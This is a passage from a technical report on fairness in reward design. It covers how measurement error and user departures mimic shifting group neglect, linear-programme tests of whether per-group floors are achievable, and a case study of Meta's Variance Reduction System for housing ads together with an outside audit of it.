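Measurement error can also look like displacement. Suppose a system serves ten groups equally well, and the designers measure each group's return with a standard error of 1 point (the typical error from observing only a sample of users). The lowest of the ten measurements will be about 1.5 points below the true value on average. If the designers measure again, there is a 90% chance that a different group comes last.

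These errors alone can make neglect seem to move from one group to another. Suppose the designers patch the reward for the lowest-scoring group and the patch does nothing. That group's next measurement will still be about 1.5 points higher on average, because the bad luck that lowered its first score is unlikely to recur. The difference between two measurements of the same group has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the largest apparent fall among the other nine groups will average a little over 2 points. The designers would wrongly conclude that the patch helped one group and harmed another.

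Fixed floors reduce false alarms but don't eliminate them. If every group's true return is 2 points above its floor, each group has a 2.3% chance of measuring below it, and there is a 21% chance that at least one of the ten will. Measuring the suspect group again on fresh data takes little effort and exposes most false alarms, since each has only a 2.3% chance of recurring. Small groups need more care because a group with a quarter as many users has twice the standard error, which raises its chance of a false alarm from 2.3% to 16%.

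### Groups whose members leave

A group's average return can rise because its worst-served members have left, and it can fall when they come back. Suppose half of group D's members have a return of 0.1 and leave, while the other half stay with a return of 0.5. If a later patch wins the first half back and gives them a return of 0.2, D's average falls from 0.5 to 0.35. With a floor of 0.4, D would seem neglected again, even though the system now treats the members who came back better than it did before they left.

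Designers can avoid this by fixing the set of users before a patch and continuing to count those who leave. If leavers count as 0, D's average falls from 0.3 to 0.25 when the first half leave. Zero may be too low a score for someone who left for a better service, but it prevents departures from looking like progress.

A group can also fall behind without any patch, because its members leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a system that its designers keep retraining on data from whoever still uses it. In each round, new users arrive, and existing users are more likely to leave if the system makes larger errors for their group. In one example, the system chooses a single number to minimise the average squared error. Half of the users want −1 and half want 1, and a user with a squared error of x stays with probability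 e⁻ˣ. Choosing 0 treats the groups equally, but this balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the system's next choice moves towards it and the other group's members leave faster, so the imbalance grows, at first by about 10% per round.

Training on the average error is a form of linear weighting in which each group's weight is its share of users, so the weights change when users leave, even if the designers don't change them. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that started out about equally accurate for two groups of the same size. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. Designers who had patched the reward shortly before the drop might well have mistaken the patch for its cause.

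There is less evidence from real people. Hashimoto and colleagues paid 1,000 online workers to copy tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then asked whether they would keep using it. In a simulation based on their answers, retention among users of African-American English was about 70% with ordinary training and 85% with a method that protects against high losses in any sizeable part of the data. Nobody in the study left a service, and the workers were copying other people's text.

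Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that, with two groups, once a group's share of users starts to change, it keeps moving in the same direction. The main condition is that a larger share leads to decisions that retain more of that group's members and fewer of the other group's. Common fairness rules don't prevent this if they equalise something other than what makes people leave. For example, a lender might approve the same share of each group while one group's members leave because of mistaken decisions. A group that keeps shrinking between patches may therefore be losing members because of this process rather than the latest patch.

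Some newer research on long-term effects doesn't model users leaving. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach repeatedly retrained simulated recommenders and found that well-configured methods for reducing popularity bias can have lasting benefits. But every simulated user rates one item per round, and the ratings come from the same distribution whatever the item, so no user can become dissatisfied or leave.

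### The largest margin above every floor

If the measurements are sound, designers can test the floors by finding the largest number t for which some policy gives every group a return of at least its floor plus t. If that t is zero or more, some policy meets every floor. In the group-blind recommender with four groups and one slot, the best policy gives each group 0.25. With floors of 0.2, t is 0.05, so the designers could raise every floor by that much. With floors of 0.3, t is −0.05, so they would have to lower every floor by 0.05 to make them all achievable.

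For a small system, a standard solver can find t exactly. Suppose the system is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions. P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, r_g(s,a) is the reward that group g receives, and f_g is the group's floor. The solver doesn't search over policies. It chooses x(s,a), the long-run share of steps on which the system is in state s and takes action a. The problem is then to maximise t subject to three conditions:

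- Σ r_g(s,a) x(s,a) ≥ f_g + t for every group g, adding over all states and actions
- Σ x(s′,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′, adding over actions on the left and over states and actions on the right
- Σ x(s,a) = 1, and no x(s,a) is negative

The first condition requires every group's return to be at least t above its floor. The second requires the system to enter each state as often as it leaves it, which must be true of any long-run average. The third requires the x(s,a) to be shares, so they can't be negative and must add up to 1. Every condition is linear, so this is a linear programme, which ordinary software can solve with many thousands of variables. The designers can then get a policy by dividing x(s,a) by the total share for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in that state. This version assumes that the long-run shares don't depend on where the system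 starts. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, a similar programme works without that assumption.

The second condition matters when an action limits which actions can follow. Suppose there are only two groups, A and D, and A's item comes in two parts, so showing it also uses up the next request. If the system starts A's item on a share x_A of requests and shows D's on a share x_D, then 2x_A + x_D = 1. Let the groups' returns be x_A and x_D. Floors of 0.3 for A and 0.5 for D can't both be met, even though they sum to only 0.8, because meeting them would take 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1 times the available requests. The largest t is about −0.033.

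The programme also lets the policy use everything in the state. If the state includes the user's group, a positive t shows only that a policy with access to the group can meet the floors. A negative t shows that no policy can meet them, because a policy with less information can't do better. Forcing the policy to act identically in states it can't tell apart generally makes the problem nonlinear and much harder to solve. The four-group example avoids this difficulty because each request is independent of the last, so a single state is enough.

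The first condition treats r_g as the reward per member, which works only if the group's share of requests is constant. If the policy affects who stays, the designers can instead subtract the floor from the reward on each of the group's requests and require the total to be at least zero. But a policy that drives away the entire group also passes this test, because a total over no requests is zero, so the designers also need to set a minimum size for each group.

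### Weights that prove the floors are out of reach

Designers can prove that floors are unreachable without examining every policy. Choose non-negative weights w_g that sum to 1, and let V(w) be the highest weighted return that any policy can achieve. If a policy puts every group at least t above its floor, its weighted return is at least the weighted floors plus t. It also can't exceed V(w), so

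t ≤ V(w) − Σ w_g f_g

for any choice of weights. If the right-hand side is negative for even one choice, no policy meets every floor. In the four-group example with equal weights, V(w) is 0.25. Floors of 0.3 give 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so they fail. Floors of 0.2 give 0.05, so these weights don't rule them out, and equal shares show that they are achievable.

Whenever the floors are unreachable, some set of weights proves it. To see this, attach a multiplier to each condition in the linear programme: w_g for each group's floor, h(s) for each state's balance of arrivals, and v for the requirement that the shares sum to 1. Collecting the terms in t and in each x(s,a) gives a second programme, the dual, which minimises v − Σ w_g f_g subject to two conditions:

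- v + h(s) ≥ Σ w_g r_g(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) for every state s and action a
- Σ w_g = 1, and no w_g is negative

For fixed weights, the first condition is the standard optimality test for a decision process whose reward is the weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The number h(s) reflects how favourable it is to start in state s, and the smallest v that satisfies the condition is V(w). A linear programme and its dual have the same optimal value, so the largest t equals the smallest possible value of V(w) − Σ w_g f_g. The floors are therefore unreachable exactly when, for some non-negative weights, the best policy's weighted return is less than the weighted sum of the floors.

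Equal weights don't always prove that the floors are unreachable. With the two-part item and floors of 0.3 and 0.5, the best weighted return under equal weights is 0.5, from showing D's item every time. This is above the weighted sum of the floors, 0.4, so it doesn't rule them out. With a weight of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on D, the best weighted return is 0.333, which is below the weighted sum of the floors, 0.367, so the floors are unreachable. These weights work because A's item takes twice as many requests as D's.

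The proof needs an upper limit on V(w), but a trained policy provides only a lower limit. Suppose all four floors are 0.23, and training with equal weights produces a policy that sometimes shows an item nobody values, so the average return is only 0.22. The floors can still be met, because equal shares would give every group 0.25. An exact solver or an argument about resources can supply the upper limit. In the four-group example, each item satisfies only one group, so the returns can't sum to more than 1 under any policy.

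### Evidence in the patch log

Large recommenders have too many states for an exact solver, but designers can sometimes tell from past patches, without more training, whether every floor can be met. If they have kept each policy and measured every group's return under it, they can look for a random mix of those policies that meets every floor. The same kind of linear programme finds the best mix, with one variable per policy.

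In the invented history at the start of the report, designers patched the four-group recommender for D and then for C, and each of the three policies left one group below its floor of 0.2. A mix of all three leaves nobody below it:

| Policy | Share of requests | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 13% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| After the patch for D | 25% | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
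| After the patch for C | 62% | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Mix | 100% | 0.376 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.208 |

The designers could therefore have known that the floors were compatible once they had the third policy, before they started on a patch for B. No mix of the first two policies could meet every floor, because C needs the first policy on at least 80% of requests and D can accept it on at most 14%. When no mix of the existing policies works, adding a newly trained policy may make one possible.

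The returns in a real log are estimates, and a search for the best mix favours policies whose measurements happened to be too high. If each return in the table had a standard error of 0.01, the mix's return for each group would have a standard error of about 0.007. The mix clears the floors by only about that much, so the designers should confirm the result on fresh data. The measurements may also be months apart, and the users may have changed in between. The mix has to keep each user on one policy if one recommendation affects what that user wants next.

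When training is imperfect, failing to find a policy that meets every group's floor does not prove that none exists. The designers may have chosen poor weights, stopped too early or used a network that never learned to serve a small group. But if they know that a policy is the best possible for its weights, its weighted return can show that the floors are impossible, even if the policy neglects some groups. With weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the best policy gives A the whole slot and has a weighted return of 0.26. A policy that gave every group at least 0.3 would have a weighted return of at least 0.3, so no policy can meet floors of 0.3, even though the only policy in the log fails just three of the groups.

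Weights that keep growing are another clue that the floors can't all be met. Suppose that after every round, as in the four-round cycle, the designers raise each group's weight by any shortfall from its floor and lower it by any excess. Under this rule, unreachable floors always make some weights grow without limit. For example, four floors of 0.3 sum to 1.2, but the returns sum to at most 1, so the total weight grows by at least 0.2 per round.

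Growing weights don't prove that the floors are unreachable, though. If a training fault prevents the system from ever showing D's item, or a logging error records D's return as zero, D's weight grows forever even with floors of 0.2. Weights that stay bounded are more informative, because the average of the past policies then gets arbitrarily close to meeting every floor.

### Signs of the four causes

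The table gives a typical sign of each cause of moving neglect and the ways in which the sign can mislead.

| Cause | Typical sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing term | One group's return stays near its lowest possible value, then jumps when the reward counts that group. | A group with very little data can also stay near the bottom. There may be no jump if the new term measures the wrong thing. |
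| Rotation | A small change in weights gives most of the slot to another group, but every group's average over many rounds is above its floor. | Groups can also take turns when the floors are unreachable. Long-run averages hide bad months and departures. |
| Shared-policy conflict | No shared policy meets every floor, but a separate policy for each group meets that group's floor. | The separate policies may need the same budget or exposure. A small group may have too little data to train its own. |
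| Binding frontier | Each patch takes as much from other groups as it gives, and the weights keep growing. | Patches can do this even when every floor is achievable. Weights also grow when training or measurement fails. |

Several causes can be present at once, as when a reward omits D and no group-blind policy can meet every floor. Designers should repeat the test whenever they change the floors or the policy class.

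It makes sense to begin with the log, because checking a mix takes almost no work. If no mix works, the designers can train a policy to maximise the smallest margin above any floor, with every group in the reward. If that also fails, they can test whether more information about users helps and look for a resource limit that would make the floors impossible to meet. In some cases they will find neither a policy that meets the floors nor a proof that none exists.

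### A statistical test for a better alternative

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a test of whether some alternative would treat two groups more equally than an existing algorithm while being more accurate for both. The question has legal importance in the United States, where a practice that harms one protected group more than others can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The test has four steps:

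1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a promising alternative, by any method.
3. Use the second part to check whether the alternative is more accurate for each group and has a smaller gap between them. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value. To claim significance at the 5% level, the median must be below 2.5%.

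The check uses separate data so that an alternative can't pass merely because it fits the data that produced it. Repeating the check on different splits makes it harder for an analyst to get the desired answer by searching for a favorable split.

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to records of 48,784 patients at a hospital whose algorithm enrolled the 3% with the highest risk scores in a programme of extra care. They judged accuracy for each group by how many chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had in the following year. Across seven splits of the data, enrolled Black patients averaged 6.3 to 6.9 illnesses and enrolled White patients 5.0 to 5.3, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. An alternative algorithm that also ignored race and enrolled about 3% of patients raised the averages to between 7.4 and 7.9 for Black patients and between 7.3 and 7.4 for White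 patients. The test's median p-value was 0.0001. The researchers could show that it was possible to cut the gap between the groups by 64% without reducing accuracy for either.

The hospital's algorithm learned to predict health costs instead of illness, so its reward was arguably missing a term. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by costs, the test no longer showed that an improvement was possible. Whether fairness and accuracy conflict therefore depends on which kind of accuracy the hospital cares about.

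The hospital measure averages only over enrolled patients, so it isn't a group return. An algorithm could score well for a group by enrolling only its few sickest members. To test floors, designers could keep the procedure but replace the three comparisons with one for each group, checking whether the group's return under the candidate policy is significantly above its floor. The policy would pass only if every group passed. In the patch log example, a standard error of 0.007 is too large for the mix to pass at the 5% level, so the designers would need at least twice as much data, even if the measured returns stayed the same.

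A positive result doesn't depend on how well the researchers searched. Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result is ambiguous, because the data may be insufficient or the search may have missed a better algorithm. Their safeguards are aimed at analysts who want to find an improvement, but a company that wants to show its floors are unreachable could get that result by searching badly.

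### Separating limits in the data from faults in the model

An upper limit on performance makes a failed search easier to interpret. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) estimate the highest accuracy that any classifier could achieve for a given gap between groups, even with unlimited data and computing power. They use this limit to separate unfairness that comes from the data ("aleatoric discrimination") from unfairness that comes from choices made in building the model ("epistemic discrimination").

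Searching through every possible classifier would be impractical, so Wang and colleagues work with tables of prediction rates. Each table gives the chance of each prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. Some tables could not come from any classifier, because a classifier can distinguish between people only through its inputs. The method finds the most accurate table that is fair enough, checks whether a classifier could produce it and, if not, adds a constraint that excludes it. Repeating this lowers the estimated accuracy limit towards the true one. Without these constraints, the estimated limit was close to 100%, which would have been useless as a benchmark.

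On datasets about income and reoffending, two existing fairness methods came close to the estimated limit. The performance of a real classifier is a lower bound on what is possible and the estimate is an upper bound, so the true limit lies in the small gap between them. Designers can bound t in the same way, using a measured policy for the lower bound and a set of weights for the upper bound.

The limit can change with the data. Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the input values for men in the income dataset and 10%, 50% or 70% of those for women, then filled each gap with the most common value. As they deleted more of the women's data, both the estimated limit and the accuracy of an existing fairness method fell. A better training method can't recover information missing from the inputs, but collecting more complete records might. If the limit keeps a group below its floor, designers should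 therefore check whether that group has worse data than the others.

The researchers made conditions favourable by training and testing the classifiers on the same data to remove sampling error. Their upper limit depends on a model that estimates each person's group and outcome from the inputs, and it could be too low if that model misses useful information. The method also restricts gaps between groups, which a classifier can narrow by performing worse for the better-served groups, whereas a floor would limit how far performance could fall for any group. The method applies only to single decisions, so a recommender that changes its users' later behaviour would need a different calculation.

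### Predicting conflict before training

Two quick measurements might reveal a conflict between objectives without the expense of training a policy first. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested both on language models in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, with helpfulness as one objective and a second quality as the other. The first measurement, the conflict rate, is how often the two objectives favour different answers in a pair of answers to the same prompt. The second is a correlation, taken before any training on preferences, that shows whether a model's more helpful answers also tend to score higher on the second quality. Tsoi and Dönmez then trained models with several different weights on the two objectives and recorded whether both improved.

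| Second objective | Source of ratings | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Human | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | Human | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | Human | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | Human | −0.16 | 23% | One |
| Shorter answers | Human | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Following instructions | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
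| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements predicted the results fairly well for the human ratings. For the GPT-4 ratings, the two objectives never improved together, although their high correlations suggested they would. Much of this apparent conflict may have come from the way the models wrote, since some produced answers of around 970 words full of repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition without retraining the models, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 for the GPT-4 objectives and barely changed for the others. The researchers can't tell whether the answers improved or the automatic scorer simply gives repetitive text lower scores.

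The sample is small, with seven pairs of objectives and one training run per model, and none of the objectives is a particular user group's satisfaction. A recommender's designers could still calculate a similar conflict rate from past data by checking how often two groups prefer different items. The rate might help them choose which groups to measure most carefully after a patch, but it wouldn't show whether the floors are compatible. In the four-group recommender, any two groups always disagree about which of their items is better, yet equal shares meet floors of 0.2.

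## Meta's system for balancing housing ads across gender and race

In January 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using a learned controller to correct the mix of men and women, and of racial groups, among the people who see each housing ad in the United States. The controller's reward depends only on whether each impression (one showing of an ad to one user) goes to a group that has had too few or too many. Outside researchers have since found that, on average, ads reached fewer people and reaching them cost more, two effects the reward leaves out.

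The system resulted from a lawsuit that the US government filed against Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government objected to options that let advertisers target or exclude protected groups, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and the algorithms that chose which members of an audience would see an ad. Those algorithms can skew who sees an ad even if the advertiser excludes nobody.

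Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* gives the terms. Meta paid the Act's maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using the similarity tool for housing ads, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

### Shares, variance and coverage

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's services in the last 30 days. The settlement compares two ratios for each group:

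- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the impressions, from every advertiser, that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

Variance, which here is not the statistical quantity of the same name, is half the total difference between them:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, adding over the groups

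If men's eligible ratio is 0.5 and their delivery ratio is 0.4, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Removing it would require shifting a tenth of the impressions from women to men. Meta calculates variance separately for gender, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and ZIP codes.

The eligible ratio counts impressions, so people who see more ads count more. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women see twice as many ads, the women's eligible ratio is two-thirds, and an ad with no variance gives them two-thirds of its impressions. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the advocacy organisation Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues for targets that don't depend on past ad delivery.

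Variance also depends only on each group's share of impressions, so it doesn't measure group returns. If an ad's eligible audience is half women and half men, and the ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, cutting both to 350 removes all the variance but leaves both groups with fewer impressions.

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at most 10%, or at most 5%. It doesn't require every ad to be balanced. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table compares the final targets with the results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

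| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as reviewer, and the Justice Department accepted it. Guidehouse calculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly Meta's figures, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. It also checked Meta's method on an artificial dataset of 10 million users.

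Meta can meet these targets without more people seeing housing ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. Coverage also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. To gauge the possible effect, the researchers used nearly 33,000 American political ads with 1.3 billion total impressions and assumed that housing ads vary in size to a similar extent. The 81% target for race lets 19% of ads miss the limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. The settlement's terms leave this gap, but the calculation is not evidence that Meta exploits it.

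### A reward that counts only who sees the ad

Whenever a user is about to reach a space for an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads that could fill it. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the new system intervenes. An ad's total bid combines the value of the impression to the advertiser with a score for the user's experience, and the controller can multiply the first part:

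total bid = advertiser bid × multiplier + quality bid

Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser bid of 2 and a quality bid of 1, and its strongest rival totals 3.5. With a multiplier of 1 on the advertiser bid, the housing ad totals 3 and loses. Raising the multiplier to 1.5 brings its total to 4, so it wins.

Meta trained one controller for gender and another for race. Each controller receives a reward after every fixed-size batch of impressions. An impression counts as +1 if it goes to a group that was under-served before the batch and −1 if it goes to one that was over-served. If an ad has reached too few men, a batch with seven impressions to men and three to women earns 7 − 3 = 4.

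Because the batch size is fixed, the reward depends only on who is in the batch. The controller earns the same reward if the ad takes twice as long to collect its ten impressions, if the advertiser pays twice as much for them, or if they all go to two people instead of ten.

The reward also does not depend on the size of the imbalance, and the controllers receive only its direction. They therefore correct a gap of 1 percentage point as strongly as a gap of 30, and near balance they probably alternate between favouring men and women. This alternation resembles the rotation that reweighting causes, but it should do little harm because each turn may last only one batch.

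The controllers work from a summary of each user's behaviour, which a separate model learns from clicks on ads, and don't receive anyone's gender or race. Since Meta calculates the reward only for whole batches, a neural network scores each impression, and training adjusts the scores until they add up to the batch's reward. A perfect score would be +1 for a member of an under-served group and −1 for a member of an over-served one. The network is therefore learning to predict group membership from behaviour, which gives the policy some of the information that a group-blind policy lacks.

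Timmaraju and colleagues note that the controller's choices don't affect which user arrives next, so it only has to pick the best action in each auction. This case is therefore weak evidence about recommenders that change what their users want later.

### Two votes and four subgroups

Meta's engineers considered combining the gender and race rewards into one. Timmaraju and colleagues describe the usual way of doing this, which is essentially the patching loop. The engineers avoided it by keeping the gender and race controllers separate and combining their votes on whether to raise the bid or leave it unchanged. A tie leaves it unchanged. The engineers also tried giving more weight to the attribute with the larger imbalance, but equal votes worked better.

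Meta built two versions of the bid adjustment. The first only raises bids, using a fixed multiplier large enough to put a housing ad at the top of its auction about 40% of the time. The second also lowers the bid whenever the first would leave it unchanged, using a multiplier small enough to put the ad at the bottom about 85% of the time. The second version is therefore better at taking impressions away from over-served groups than at winning them for under-served ones. Imana and colleagues say the system in use both raises and lowers bids.

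Voting can balance an ad's delivery by gender and by race but unbalance it across combinations of the two. Suppose there are only two racial groups, the four subgroups below have equal eligible ratios, and an ad goes too often to women and to white people. If the controllers identify everyone correctly, only Black men get two votes for a higher bid. Suppose also that their extra impressions come from the other three subgroups in proportion to how many each had.

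| Subgroup | Eligible ratio | Share before | Votes to raise the bid | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 25% | 5% | 2 | 32% |
| Black women | 25% | 25% | 1 | 18% |
| White men | 25% | 25% | 1 | 18% |
| White women | 25% | 45% | 0 | 32% |

After the correction, men and women each have half of the impressions, and so do Black and white users, so both variances are zero. But Black women started with the right share and now have too little. They are also displaced, meaning they see the ad less often than before, unless its total impressions grow by 40%.

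The numbers are invented, and Timmaraju and colleagues report results only for gender and race separately, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens in practice. Ebadolahi criticises the system for offering no protection against discrimination based on a combination of identities, or on grounds such as disability and national origin. The government's complaint alleged discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, but the settlement's measurements cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with classifiers, narrowing the gap on one attribute often widened it on another. If that happened here with disability, the compliance reports would not show it.

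### Meta's two-week test

Meta tested both versions in simulated auctions and then on live ads for two weeks. The table shows the reduction in non-conforming ads, those with at least 300 impressions and a variance above 10%.

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84.08% | 53.77% | 50.79% | 30.45% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92.25% | 76.36% | 67.68% | 53.95% |

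These are relative reductions. A fall of 76.36% could mean that non-conforming ads went from 40% of the total to 9%, or from 4% to 1%, and Timmaraju and colleagues don't give the starting level. Still, balance improved for both gender and race, so the results show no sign that balancing gender worsened the balance for race. A test with only one controller switched on would have shown more directly whether correcting one attribute worsens the other.

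The version that also lowers bids did better on both attributes, which is expected because the measure rewards removing impressions as much as adding them. The reported results cover variance but not how many people saw the ads or how much advertisers paid, so they can't show whether under-served groups gained anything beyond a larger share.

### An audit with paired ads

Imana and colleagues investigated those missing quantities as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once with the housing label that switches the system on and once without it. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. Its audience came from a list of 30,000 people in North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers tested six ads for both gender and race and repeated every test on three audiences, making 36 pairs.

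None of the six ads was for housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. The researchers expected the ads for a hair product and golf to skew towards Black women and white men respectively. The other four were for two universities, insurance and a financial product. Such ads made the system's effect easier to see, but the system may affect real housing ads differently, since those might start out less skewed. The comparison also includes any other effect the label has on how Meta delivers an ad.

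The system reduced variance. For race, variance was above 10% for all 18 unlabelled ads and below 10% for all 18 labelled ads, 15 of which were below 5%. Variance by gender was lower to begin with, and 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads were already below 5%. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratios of the labelled ads, which favours the system because it measures those ads against their own average. However, the sizes of the audiences that Meta matched to real accounts gave almost the same baseline, 43% Black and 45% male, compared with the researchers' estimates of 42% and 45%.

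With the system on, the average number of people reached fell by 9.82% and the average cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. The controller's reward includes neither reach nor cost, and both got worse, as the omitted-attribute theorem would suggest. But reach did not fall to its minimum, perhaps because fixed multipliers limit what the controller can do.

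A fall in total reach does not by itself show that the system is inefficient, because one group can cost more to reach than another. If it costs 2 cents to reach a man and 1 cent to reach a woman, a $20 budget could reach 400 men and 1,200 women, or about 667 of each. The balanced version reaches 17% fewer people in total but more men, which would be a trade-off along the Pareto frontier.

The results for the hair-product ad are harder to explain in this way. In four of its six pairs, both groups had lower reach with the system on. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching gain for the other. When both groups lose and the budget is the same, ordinary delivery is better for both in terms of reach. This looks like levelling down, or something worse, since the group that was meant to benefit also lost.

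Six pairs of one ad are a small sample, so chance may have contributed to the results. The two copies in each pair went to different audiences to keep the copies from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Each campaign lasted only a day. Imana and colleagues saw the system take effect after a few hours, but in Meta's own test the overall improvement took about two weeks to level off, so one-day campaigns may not represent longer ones. Imana and colleagues later corrected an error in the figures for men, which did not change their conclusions.

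The audit compares results with one intervention on and off. It can't show neglect moving from group to group, because nobody added a second patch to help those who lost from the first. The losses also fell partly on advertisers and on both groups at once, whereas in the patching loop one group loses after another group gains.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tested whether the lost reach was avoidable. They ran separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 experiments with the same six ads.

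For each of the four reported groups (Black, white, male and female users), splitting the budget reached more people in the great majority of experiments. Since the budgets were equal, splitting also cost less per person reached.

This is evidence against a binding frontier. If Meta's system had already been on the frontier for reach, no use of the same $20 could have reached more people in every group. At least some of the loss of reach seems to come from the way Meta's system works, though a designer who saw only the first experiment might have accepted the loss as necessary for balance.

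The experiment does not show that splitting the budget would satisfy the settlement. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach, and Imana and colleagues report reach and cost but not variance. If split campaigns exceeded the 10% limit, they would reach more people but with too little balance to comply. The experiment also compares split campaigns only with Meta's system, so it's unclear whether every group would do as well as under ordinary delivery.

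Splitting the budget also requires information that most advertisers don't have. The auditors knew each person's race and gender from voter records, and Meta doesn't allow housing advertisers to target by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget itself, using its existing estimates of race. Meta would then be choosing ads by race and gender more openly than with a controller that relies on inferences from behaviour, and this would raise the same legal and privacy objections as any use of group labels. Adding disability would turn four campaigns into eight, with $2.50 each.

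They present splitting as an illustration, not a finished proposal. Meta could instead keep its controller and require that a corrected ad get at least as many impressions as it would have had without the correction, which would restore part of the missing term. It could also share the extra cost with advertisers. The audit did not test either idea.

### After the settlement

Meta's public account of the system, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), was written before the audit and so doesn't address it. Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, cites the independent reviewer's findings that Meta met its targets and says approaches to fairness in advertising are still evolving.

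Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, along with the binding coverage targets and the reports required every four months. Meta could keep using the system for housing ads voluntarily. It had already chosen to use it for employment and credit ads in the United States, which the settlement never required. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running for housing ads since June.

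The voluntary version seemed much weaker when Imana and colleagues tested it. They ran the hair-product ad on three audiences with each label. Black users received about 43–44% of impressions with a housing label, 55–60% with an employment or credit label, and 60–65% with no label. With the employment and credit labels, the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applied to housing. The test used only one ad, which was unrelated to jobs or loans, but it suggests that the same technology may correct much less when nobody sets a target for it.

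## Repairs when every group can be served

If some policy would meet every group's floor, the right repair depends on why the system hasn't found it. If the reward leaves out a group, designers should add that group's return. If the reward already includes every group but the neglect keeps moving from one to another, they should change how they revise the weights, for example by damping the updates or mixing past policies. If one policy has to serve users it can't tell apart, designers should give it information that distinguishes them.

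One repair can't stand in for another. Better information about D's members, for example, doesn't help them if the reward still ignores D.

### Penalties for missing a floor

A bonus for D's return is the obvious way to add D, and it is another form of linear weighting. If the group-blind recommender with four groups and one slot also earned money whenever it showed A's item, either A or D would get the whole slot, depending on the size of the bonus.

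A penalty for missing the floors works better:

reward = A's share − λ × (total shortfall of all four groups below their floors)

With floors of 0.2 and any λ above 1, the best policy gives A 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. Taking a request from D would add more in penalties than it gained in reward, and giving D an extra one would gain nothing. The designers therefore need only a large enough λ and, as with the square-root rewards, a learning method that can handle long-run averages.

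### Training against all the floors together

A patch for one group does not protect the others. In the invented history, the first patch for D pushed C below its floor, although A had far more to spare. Training against all four floors would have taken the requests from A instead.

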